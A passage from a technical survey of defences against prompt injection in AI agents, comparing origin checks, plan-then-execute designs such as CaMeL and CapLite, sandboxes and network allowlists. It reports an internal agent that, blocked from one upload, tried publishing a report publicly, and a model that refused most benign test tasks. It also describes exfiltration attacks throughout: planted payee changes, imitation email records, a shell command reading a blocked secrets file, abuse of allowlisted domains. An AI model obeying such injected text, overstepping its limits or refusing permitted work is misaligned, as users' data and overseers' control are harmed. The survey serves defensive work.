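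To measure the router's contribution, Ma and colleagues replaced it with fixed policies and ran GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn again:

| Policy | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must be in the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Default rules only | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Rules adjusted by the router | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Any value found in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |

The router therefore recovers most of the tasks that a strict policy would block, but it has to be a capable model. Over the 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, which raised the attack success rate to 5.8%. A developer can prevent this by ignoring any change that loosens a default. That reduced attack success to zero with every router, but agents using the three cheaper routers then completed only 15.0 to 18.3% of tasks. With a weak router, using the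 default rules alone would be simpler.

### Accepting addresses from typed fields

SPILLWAY, which Lim and colleagues published in November 2026, relies on the structure of what tools return and needs no router. A mail tool typically returns each email as a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and body, and the tool's code declares what type of value each field holds. The mail system fills in the sender, while whoever wrote the email controls the body. An address can therefore count as a possible recipient if it appears in a typed field such as "sender", but not if it appears only in the body.

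SPILLWAY's code reads these records before the application turns them into text for the model. It builds a list of values from fields that hold an identity, such as an email address, or that have a routing role, such as sender, recipient or participant. When the agent makes a call, the code checks each destination:

- If the user's request contains the destination, this check accepts it.
- If the destination appears only in tool results, it must be on the list and must not also appear in free text.
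- If it appears in neither place, the agent has probably invented it, and the code refuses it.

The request "Reply to her" passes the check if her address is in the sender field of her email. Unlike ROPE, this check doesn't require the user to name her.

Two more rules keep attackers' addresses off the list. The code takes values only from read-only tools, because an injection might otherwise make the agent save an attacker's address as a meeting participant, and the address would then count as trusted. The code also adds no values from a read that outside text told the agent to make, such as opening a record that only an injection mentioned.

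Refusing addresses that also appear in free text will sometimes block legitimate replies, because many people put their email address in their signature, which is part of the body. SPILLWAY has other fixed rules that can allow such a recipient, for example when the address belongs to a contact the user named. If those rules don't apply, a language model acting as a judge can overturn the refusal, but only if it finds both that the user's task implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content.

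The judge is the weak point in this design, so Lim and colleagues limit what it can approve. Before the agent reads a tool result, a filter with fixed rules removes text that looks like instructions to the agent, including claims that a payee's account has changed. SPILLWAY keeps a copy of the removed text, and the judge can't approve a destination that appears in it. When the researchers switched off the filter, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill". It also accepted an attacker's address as a meeting participant. Both calls fitted the user's task, which is what the judge was checking.

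### What SPILLWAY achieved

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on 12 combinations of model and AgentDojo suite, and the standard attack caused no redirections in any of them. With SPILLWAY, average utility under attack was 47.4%, compared with 41.7% for undefended agents, while average benign utility fell from 54.0% to 52.2%.

Utility under attack rose in seven of the 12 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in four. About two-thirds of the total gain came from GPT-4o-mini on the Workspace suite, where utility rose from 39.8% to 86.3%. With the small Qwen3-8B model on Slack, utility fell from 41.9% to 28.6%.

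The filter also has an advantage on this test because one of its rules removes text marked with the benchmark's own attack template, and an agent that never reads the injection is more likely to finish the user's task. The security result depends less on this rule, since in a separate test on Qwen3-8B the destination check stopped every redirection in all four suites without the filter or the judge.

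Attacks that didn't use the standard template were slightly more successful. PISmith, the trained attacker, had an average success rate of 0.6% against SPILLWAY, compared with 56.8% against undefended GPT-4o-mini. PISmith's injections were written in advance and not adapted to SPILLWAY, so an attacker who could learn from SPILLWAY's refusals might do better.

### Why code has to read the fields

A typed field protects the user only if code reads it directly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) shows that models can confuse a field with text that imitates one. In the paper's email example, the attacker writes a message whose body resembles the start of a second email, including a sender field with a colleague's address. The mail tool correctly returns one email from the attacker, but the model may interpret it as two, with the second from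 the colleague.

This attack contains no instruction for the model to obey, so training a model to ignore injected instructions does little to stop it. On a version of AgentDojo, ordinary injections succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time, while imitation records succeeded 49.1% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to reproduce the record format exactly. In separate tests on six models, imitation records in JSON, a common data format, succeeded 31.3 to 43.3% of the time despite incorrect punctuation.

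ROPE and SPILLWAY both read the original records in code, so they treat an address in an imitation sender field as part of the body. Neither team tested this attack, and it could still make the model choose the wrong value among those the check accepts. If Alice and Bob have both emailed the user, an imitation record might lead the agent to send Alice's document to Bob. In tests by Choi and colleagues, only the strict version of CaMeL, which tracks how data flows through the agent's whole task, stopped every attack. Agents using it completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

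Trusted records also need protection from the agent itself. Suppose an agent can save the account number from a bill to the user's list of payees, and a later check trusts that list. An attacker could send a bill with their own account number, and once the agent saved it, a payment to that account would pass the check. Ma and colleagues therefore require the agent's changes to a trusted record to pass a check at least as strict as the later checks that rely on that record.

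### When the attacker is the sender

An attacker can email the user from a genuine address, so the sender field can be accurate and still contain the attacker's address. Lim and colleagues tested this outside their main experiments by changing five emails so that each injection came from the attacker's address. They ran Qwen3-8B on 126 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal, and SPILLWAY let no attack through.

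That result is weak evidence of how well SPILLWAY works, because the undefended agent fell for only one of the 126 attacks. In that attack, the destination check alone refused the recipient because the injection repeated the attacker's address in the body. With the filter also on, the agent never tried to send the email. An attacker could instead ask for a reply without writing out an address. Under the published rules, the destination check would then accept the address from the sender field, and the user would depend on the filter or the model to recognise the request as malicious.

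ROPE accepts an authenticated sender's address only if the user named that sender. "Reply to the latest email" names nobody, so by default ROPE refuses the sender's address, whether the sender is an attacker or an honest correspondent. PACT also refuses the address by default in both cases, because it treats the email as outside text.

A user may also name someone who turns out to be dishonest. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases in which the attacker has a legitimate role in the task, such as supplier or buyer. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which gives $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the refund as $1,074.99. The agent has to read that evidence, but the buyer has no right to set the refund.

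These attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models without a defence. A defence that restricts tool calls with automatically written policies reduced this only to 15.4%, because the attacks mostly changed values inside calls that the task needed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each important argument should come only from a source with the authority to set it. This is narrower than ROPE's rule, which lets a source the user names fill any argument whose policy accepts named sources. However, a narrower rule can also prevent agents from completing their tasks. When the researchers gave CaMeL trust labels for individual fields, attack success fell to 1.3%, but task completion in the absence of an attack fell from 95.3% to 13.3%.

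### How the three designs compare

| | PACT | ROPE | SPILLWAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the policy? | Developer or software, once for each tool | Developer sets defaults, and a model adjusts them for each request | Developer sets fixed rules for the tools |
| What must be true of records? | Each tool's output has the right trust level | The platform verifies senders, and outsiders can't write to protected records | Outsiders can't put their own values in identity fields |
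| Can a model overturn a refusal? | No | No | Yes, within limits |
| What if the attacker is the sender? | Refuses the address by default | Refuses it unless the user named the attacker | Accepts it unless free text repeats it |

The published scores don't show which design is best, because each team ran its own comparison. The PACT paper doesn't compare PACT with the other two, which came out later. Lim and colleagues tested ROPE, but in their 12 main combinations they used each agent's own model as the router. Some of these models are small, and Ma and colleagues had already shown that ROPE performs worse with a weak router.

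Lim and colleagues also ran ROPE with its intended router, Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a fairer comparison. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, averaged over its three suites:

| Defence | Tested by | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | Ma and colleagues | 29.4% | 0.3% |
| ROPE | Lim and colleagues | 38.5% | 1.8% |
| SPILLWAY | Lim and colleagues | 44.8% | 0.0% |

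The two teams' figures for ROPE's utility differ by nine percentage points, which is more than SPILLWAY's lead of about six in the second team's tests. The test setup therefore matters at least as much as the choice between these two defences. A developer would learn more from running both on the agent's own tools than from these figures, with the attacker as the sender in some of the tests.

### Paying a bill under each design

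Suppose a user gives an agent a file containing an electricity bill and says "pay this bill". The request contains no account number. In the attacked version, someone has added a note to the bill saying that the company's account has changed.

PACT finds the account number in the file and labels it as outside text. The account argument requires a value at least as trusted as the user's request, so PACT refuses the payment whether the bill is genuine or altered.

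ROPE also refuses both. In a test by Ma and colleagues, an agent downloaded a harmless bill from a simulated company website and called the payment tool with the right account number and amount. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the call and the bill went unpaid. ROPE could have accepted the number if the company had put it in the text of an authenticated email and the user had named the company as the sender. It would then also have accepted a false number from an attacker who had taken over the company's mailbox.

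SPILLWAY first rejects the account because it appears only in free text, and the judge may then reconsider. If the bill is unaltered, the judge can approve the payment because the user asked the agent to pay. If the bill has been altered, the filter should remove the note and record the attacker's account, which stops the judge from approving a payment to it.

An attacker who can edit the whole bill could replace the account number without adding a note. The filter would probably find nothing to remove. The judge receives the user's request and the proposed payment, which both look the same whichever account is in the bill. SPILLWAY might therefore pay the attacker, while PACT and ROPE would still refuse. Accepting this risk lets SPILLWAY pay some honest bills that the other two can't. In a test with Qwen3-8B, adding the judge raised utility under attack on the banking suite by 4.2 percentage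 points.

All three designs work better if the user has paid the company before. With PACT, the developer can write a procedure that certifies accounts from a protected list of suppliers. With ROPE, the router can allow accounts from past payments if the request implies a known payee. SPILLWAY can take the account from the recipient field of an earlier payment, although the judge may still have to approve it because the bill repeats the number as free text.

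The developer should use outgoing payments, rather than all transactions, to identify accepted destinations. A list of all transactions also includes accounts that have sent the user money, and anyone can get onto that list by sending a small amount. SPILLWAY's published rules treat "sender" as a routing field, so an attacker who sends the user money could make their own account an accepted destination.

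### Asking the user about a new payee

A new supplier has no protected record yet, so the application should ask the user before paying the first bill. The wording of the question matters because the agent may have been misled. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent asked for permission to email a report to the user's boss, but the call also had an outside address in the BCC field. When the agent wrote the approval request, it mentioned only the boss, and all 15 language models acting as approvers approved the call. When ordinary code displayed the call's arguments, including both recipients, all 15 rejected it.

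People in a hurry may be less attentive than those models, but even a careful person can't notice a recipient that the request leaves out. Choi and colleagues found related problems in commercial agents. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on a page element without saying which one. Three coding agents asked before running a command, but the reasoning they displayed repeated the model's mistake about who had recommended the command.

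For a payment, code should show the full account number, the amount, and a notice that the number came from the bill and that the user has never paid this account. The attacker may have changed the bill, so the user needs to check the account number against something the attacker can't edit, such as an earlier paper bill, or call the biller at a phone number they already have. Once the user confirms the account, the application can save it as a protected record, so next month's payment won't need the same confirmation.

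## Fixing the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text

An origin check inspects a tool call after the model has read text that an attacker may have written. A developer can also fix which calls that send data will run before the agent reads anything but the user's request. An injection that the agent reads later then can't add such a call. The difficulty is filling in the arguments that the request doesn't specify.

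### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary code, which he calls the controller, passes work between them. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

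1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores the text under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

The privileged model sees only the two names. An email with an instruction to delete everything in the mailbox can corrupt the summary, but the model with the delete tool never reads it. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories before showing it to the privileged model.

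Willison described his own design as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a developer who adds a feature carelessly could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

### What a fixed list of calls leaves open

The plan-then-execute pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, is less strict. A model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request, then carries them out and reads the results, but it can't add to the list. Their example is the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls: read today's calendar, and send an email to john.doe@company.com with the body still blank. An attacker who has put text in a calendar entry can change the body, but can't change the recipient or cause a second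 email.

The recipient is safe here because the plan already contains it. If the plan leaves the recipient blank, the model fills it in after reading untrusted text, and an attacker can again influence the choice. A blank can be dangerous even when the tools look harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

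Willison's two-model design has the same gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits Google DeepMind researchers with finding it. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. The quarantined model has to read them to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then runs the calls as planned, but sends the document to the attacker.

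### CaMeL's program and its interpreter

The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, closed this gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("the document Bob wants", notes)
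document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It tags every value with the sources it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. The interpreter computed `address` from `notes`, so the address's tags include the notes' source. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. One policy might require that the recipient come from a trusted source, and another that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If outsiders can edit the meeting notes, the first policy stops the email or asks the user to approve the address.

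PACT, described in the previous section, also checks the source of each argument, but it must infer the source from finished text, while CaMeL's interpreter records it as the program runs. CaMeL's program is also written before any tool runs, so software can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a model of all its possible paths and check them against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, their software describes that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan before the agent makes any tool calls.

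CaMeL has several weaknesses:

- Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison also worries that users who receive too many approval requests will say yes to all of them.
- Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, although the privileged model wrote every branch beforehand.
- The interpreter can miss a dependency. A variable may keep a trusted label even though its value depended on a condition in untrusted text.

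The last two points come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a problem when several CaMeL agents work together. In the paper's test, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and put a summary of them in a written instruction to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so an injection in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider as well as send the Slack message the user wanted. This happened even though each agent followed its own plan. The researchers prevented it by passing instructions and data between agents separately, so that no agent's privileged model reads the data.

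### How CapLite works

Small models often can't write a program that CaMeL's interpreter will run. CapLite, by Xu and colleagues, doesn't need one. It takes its rules from the tool schemas, as described earlier, and the model never writes anything that determines what is allowed. A run goes through six components:

1. The planner sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It lists up to ten calls, and for each argument it either copies a value from the request or leaves a placeholder, such as `$event_id`. The calls that send or change something are now committed, and no later component can add, remove or reorder them.
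2. The reader makes up to ten read-only calls and can adapt its searches to what it finds. Code refuses any web address that the request doesn't state.
3. The binder fills each placeholder by choosing from the list of candidates described earlier. For an authority argument, such as a recipient or an amount, the list contains only values that the request states.
4. The composer writes free text, such as the body of an email.
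5. The mediator, which is ordinary code, checks each committed call before it runs. Every authority argument has to match a value in the request exactly, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1. The first refusal stops all the remaining committed calls.
6. The reporter writes the answer to the user.

This design gives two guarantees. Suppose the planner commits the calls *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ. The calls that actually run are then always

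*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ for some *k* ≤ *n*

in that order. The agent may stop early, but it can't make a call that was missing from the plan. The second guarantee concerns every authority argument *v* in those calls:

*v* ∈ *G*(*q*) ∪ *C*

Here *G*(*q*) is the set of values stated in the request *q*, and *C* is the set of values the user has confirmed. Both guarantees hold even if the model follows every injection it reads, provided the request is trustworthy and the tools are marked correctly.

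An injection can still alter dates, the text of a message and the final answer. If the request mentions two people and the plan leaves the recipient open, the injection might also make the binder choose the wrong person.

### Three defences that rely on the model's own rules

The CapLite paper compares CapLite with CaMeL and three other defences. In those four, the agent's own model writes something that code then enforces.

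*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has the model turn the user's request into a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The model proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while the rest need approval from the user or from an automatic setting.

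In IPIGuard (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model plans its tool calls as a graph that shows which results each call depends on. As it carries out the plan, it fills in missing arguments and can add read-only calls but no others. If an injected instruction needs the same tool as the user's task, the model makes a pretend call that satisfies the instruction, IPIGuard returns a made-up result, and the model then fills in the real call.

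In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model plans a sequence of tool calls with a checklist for their arguments. If a call departs from the plan, it passes automatically if it is read-only. Otherwise, the model judges whether it fits the user's intent. *DRIFT* also removes conflicting instructions from tool results before the agent stores them.

### The comparison on 15 models

Xu and colleagues tested all five defences on the same 15 open-weight models that they used for the undefended agents. Each defence used one model for all its roles. They ran AgentDojo's standard attack 13,935 times against each defence.

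| Defence | Successful attacks | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

If the runs were independent, zero successful attacks on CapLite would mean a true success rate of at most about 0.02%. The two guarantees are better evidence, because they don't depend on how the attacker words the injection. The researchers also checked the logs of 25,452 CapLite runs with separate code and found no call that broke either guarantee.

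In a single run of the password-change task mentioned earlier, DRIFT let the agent send money to the attacker, as the undefended agent had. Progent blocked the payment, IPIGuard made no transfer, and CaMeL stopped with an empty answer. CapLite changed only the password because it had committed no other change.

The table doesn't show IPIGuard's weakness with read-only calls. An and colleagues regard a visit to a website chosen by the attacker as harmless, but a web address can carry the user's data, as the ShadowLeak attack demonstrated. When Xu and colleagues injected instructions to fetch such an address, 69 of 168 attempts succeeded against IPIGuard, compared with 85 against undefended agents and none against CaMeL or CapLite.

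### When the model's mistakes become permissions

The results in the table reflect how each defence handles the model's mistakes. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model's output decides what is allowed, so these defences fail open. If the model writes a policy that is too permissive, code enforces it and the attack succeeds. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard's graphs on 13 and DRIFT's plans on 11. On the other four models, no attacks succeeded against DRIFT, but the agents completed fewer than 10% of their tasks.

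Another problem, besides generous policies, was that Progent's policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the calls to send or change something that agents attempted under attack, depending on the model.

In CaMeL, the model writes the program to run, and people write the policies that determine which actions are allowed. A bad program usually doesn't run, so the task fails without exposing the user's data. On eight of the 15 models, CaMeL had no runnable program in more than 15% of runs. On Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68%, because the model often returned no code. Failed programs also account for many of CaMeL's model calls, since the model gets up to ten attempts to repair each one. In one Slack task, CaMeL made 30 calls to Qwen3-1.7B without running any tools, while CapLite finished the task with four calls.

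The three defences that failed open look much safer in their designers' own AgentDojo tests, which used larger models:

| Defence | Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| IPIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 1.4% |

The failure rates on small models therefore probably don't carry over to the best commercial ones. But using a larger model doesn't reliably lower them. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success against Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, with 32 billion parameters. The larger models were more likely to follow injections, and the policies they wrote didn't make up for it. Even a very capable model can write a policy that wrongly permits an action, so the developer has to measure how often that happens.

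### Which parts of CapLite stop the attacks

Xu and colleagues tested which components matter by removing them one at a time on eight of the models, with 7,432 attacked runs for each version.

| Version | Successful attacks | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,258 | 47.2% | 37.4% |
| CapLite | 0 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| CapLite without the mediator | 106 | 31.2% | 29.6% |
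| CapLite with new writing calls allowed after reading | 53 | 27.7% | 27.0% |

Without the mediator, the agent still can't add calls, but an attacker's value can fill a blank in a planned call. This gap in plan-then-execute let attacks through on all eight models.

In the last version, the mediator still checks every value, but the planner can add calls after seeing the tool results. An injection can then make the planner add a call whose authority arguments all appear in the request. For example, if a user mentions two colleagues but wants to email only one, an injection could make the agent email the other.

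Either restriction alone reduces successful attacks by more than 90% compared with no defence, though part of that drop may come from agents getting less done. Blocking the remaining attacks requires both restrictions.

CapLite completes 21.6 percentage points fewer benign tasks than the undefended agent on these models. Removing the mediator recovers only 5.6 of those points, so most of the loss has little to do with checking values. Across all 15 models, the largest group of failures, 43%, came from plans in which a necessary call was wrong or missing. In most of those, the planner had committed no call that sends or changes anything. In another 38% of failures, nothing had stopped the plan, and the agent had often answered a question wrongly.

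### A task that can be fixed in advance

Suppose the user writes "send today's schedule to my boss at john.doe@company.com". Under CapLite's rules, the planner commits to sending one email to that address, with a placeholder for the body. The reader then opens the calendar, which contains an outsider's invitation with an injected instruction to send the schedule elsewhere. The reader has no sending tool, so the injection can't produce another email. The composer writes the message, the mediator confirms that the address appears in the user's request, and the email goes to the boss.

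This user loses almost nothing when the agent commits to its actions early, because the agent doesn't need to read the calendar to know what to do with it. But the request must contain the address. If it contained only "my boss John Doe", CapLite would stop and prompt for the address. The plan that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give for that wording already includes the address, so the application must have supplied it from a trusted source, such as the user's contacts.

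A task can also have predictable steps but an unpredictable number of them. If the user wants to tell all their regular collaborators about a holiday, the agent has to find out who they are and email each of them. A CaMeL program can do this with a loop, but CapLite's plan is a fixed list with no loops or branches. This may be why CaMeL did better on models that write programs reliably. On Gemma-4-12B, it completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, compared with CapLite's 42.0%.

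### A task that can't

Shi and colleagues give an example where early commitment fails. The user asks the agent to carry out whatever is in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The task in the email is to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack. The planner can determine from the request only that it must find the email. CapLite would not have committed a call to post to Slack before reading the email, so it would be unable to carry out the task. A CaMeL program would have to include a step for every action that Alice might ask for.

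Progent can complete the task because its policy can grow. The first policy allows only the search for Alice's email. After reading the email, the model proposes allowing three more tools, including the one that posts to Slack, and an approver accepts. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows so that messages can go only to that name. Another email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model follows it and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver identifies this as a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

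The protection then depends on the approver, who receives honest and malicious proposals in the same form. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, few enough for a person to read properly. An and colleagues advise users not to make requests that authorise whatever an outside text says. An injection in that text would look like part of the task.

In tests of *DRIFT* with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a fixed plan cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.1%, but it also cut benign utility from 63.6% to 43.2%. Letting the model approve departures from the plan raised utility to 58.5% and attack success to 5.4%. Li and colleagues found that the fixed plan did about as well as the flexible one on tasks of one or two tool calls, but much worse on tasks of three or more. CaMeL, using the same model, completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which are less predictable than AgentDojo's.

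### Whether stronger models lose less

Most of the models in the 15-model comparison are small, and the researchers ran them with extended reasoning switched off, which probably made planning harder. The best evidence on stronger models comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested CaMeL in teams of agents. They used AgentDojo's tasks, divided among specialised agents, and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack:

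| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no defence | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no defence | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points on the AgentDojo tasks, while GPT-4.1 lost 40. Fable 5 refused more than half of these tasks even without an attack, perhaps because they resemble a security test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. On AssetOpsBench, however, Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than GPT-4.1 did.

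These results understate CaMeL's drawbacks because the researchers switched on no policies. They measured the effect of planning before reading, but not the effect of refusing a recipient or stopping to ask about one. They also added a description of each tool's output format, because the privileged model writes code to handle output it never receives. A developer who omits these descriptions will probably get worse results.

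CapLite has no published results on models this strong, and results from the largest models tested give little sign that the loss shrinks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 90.7% of benign tasks without a defence and 42.3% with CapLite. A better planner should leave out fewer calls, which would address the most common cause of failure. But it still couldn't write a loop in CapLite's fixed list, or base the list on what Alice's email says, because the list is fixed before the email is read.

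## Limiting browsers, shells and other general-purpose tools

The controls described so far suit tools whose arguments have a known meaning, such as a recipient or an account number. But a single argument to a browser or a shell (a tool that runs text commands on a computer) can express almost any operation. Suppose an agent can email only the user's manager, through a narrow tool like `submit_report`. If the agent also has a shell, it can upload the same report to any server with one command.

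A limit in the schema does little to restrict general-purpose tools, so the developer has to put the limit in the network connection or in code that inspects each outgoing request.

### How a general tool restores a removed operation

By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity does not open files that a project keeps out of its shared code, which often include a file of secret keys. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes an attack in which instructions on a web page directed the agent to collect those keys. Two file-reading tools blocked access to the file, so the agent printed it with a shell command.

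This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate check blocked the attempt.

An origin check doesn't always help either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee supplied the text, this was a direct injection, and an origin check would have found the attacker's address in the user's own request and accepted it. Anthropic concludes that only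 limits on the agent's environment would have worked, with a network rule blocking the upload and a file rule keeping the credentials out of reach.

### Cutting off the network

A shell with no network connection can process private files but can't send them anywhere. Claude Code has a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can read files and write to the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent rarely has to ask before acting inside it. But the sandbox needs maintenance because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

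A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of that machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine's network rules don't restrict those servers, so the developer has to check separately what they can send.

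OpenAI offers a similar restriction, called Lockdown Mode, for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injection can still make the model request an address that contains private data, but the attacker's server never receives the request. The mode also turns off agent mode, file downloads and Deep Research, the agent that the ShadowLeak attack exploited.

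Lockdown Mode removes a good deal, including up-to-date search results, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. The help page, *Lockdown Mode*, adds that the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, or automatically disable connected apps in workspaces that an administrator manages. The page advises administrators to judge each app's write actions by who could see the result, which is a good test for any tool that changes something. If they can't confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result, they should leave the action off, even in an app they trust.

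### Allowing a list of hosts

Agents that install software or look up documentation need some network access. Codex lets a developer list the permitted domains and HTTP methods (types of web request, such as GET for fetching a page and POST for submitting data). In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, an allowlist stopped every leak, but in real products, data has escaped through hosts on the allowlist.

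Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that checking only the first domain can miss an attacker's server later in the chain. The code has to check each address before requesting it.

An attacker may also have an account on a permitted service. In the PromptArmor attack described earlier, Claude Cowork uploaded files to Anthropic's own service with the attacker's key. *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red in October 2025 by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, had already shown the same weakness in the environment where Claude runs code. The default network setting there was called "package managers only", but it also permitted access to Anthropic's service. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, and five days later confirmed that this was a mistake.

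Anthropic now compares allowlisting a domain to granting a capability, because an attacker can use every function the domain offers. When Anthropic allowlisted its own service, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Developers should therefore list the operations and accounts an agent may use, as well as the hosts.

Some services accept data without an account or key. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images to load from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can save data contained in the URL of a GET request, so an injection sent the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form through what looked like a request for an image. Blocking POST requests would not have prevented this. Before allowing a domain for one purpose, the developer has to check whether anyone can collect data through its other services.

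Default lists need the same review. The default list for Antigravity's browser tool included webhook.site, a service for recording the requests it receives. The attacker in the case above used it to collect the stolen keys.

A permitted domain can also change owners. Salesforce restricted where its Agentforce assistant could load images from, but one permitted domain had lapsed and was available to buy, according to the security company Noma, quoted in the trade publication Salesforce Ben. Noma's researchers registered the domain, then used a public web form to submit a sales enquiry containing an injection. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, its answer included an image URL on that domain with customers' email addresses attached. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce has recovered the domain and now enforces a list of trusted URLs for the agent's output. An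 allowlist identifies a domain but not its owner, so somebody has to check regularly that the owner hasn't changed.

Smaller mistakes can widen a list too. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that retrieves web pages, notes that permitting a domain also permits all its subdomains. This is risky on services that give each customer a subdomain. The documentation also warns about look-alike names, such as one that replaces a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter.

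### Opening only addresses that already exist

A research agent has to visit sites that nobody could have listed in advance. A better rule for such an agent is that it may open an exact address only if that address existed independently of the user's private data. An attack like ShadowLeak needs a new address that contains the data, so this rule blocks the attack even when the site looks harmless.

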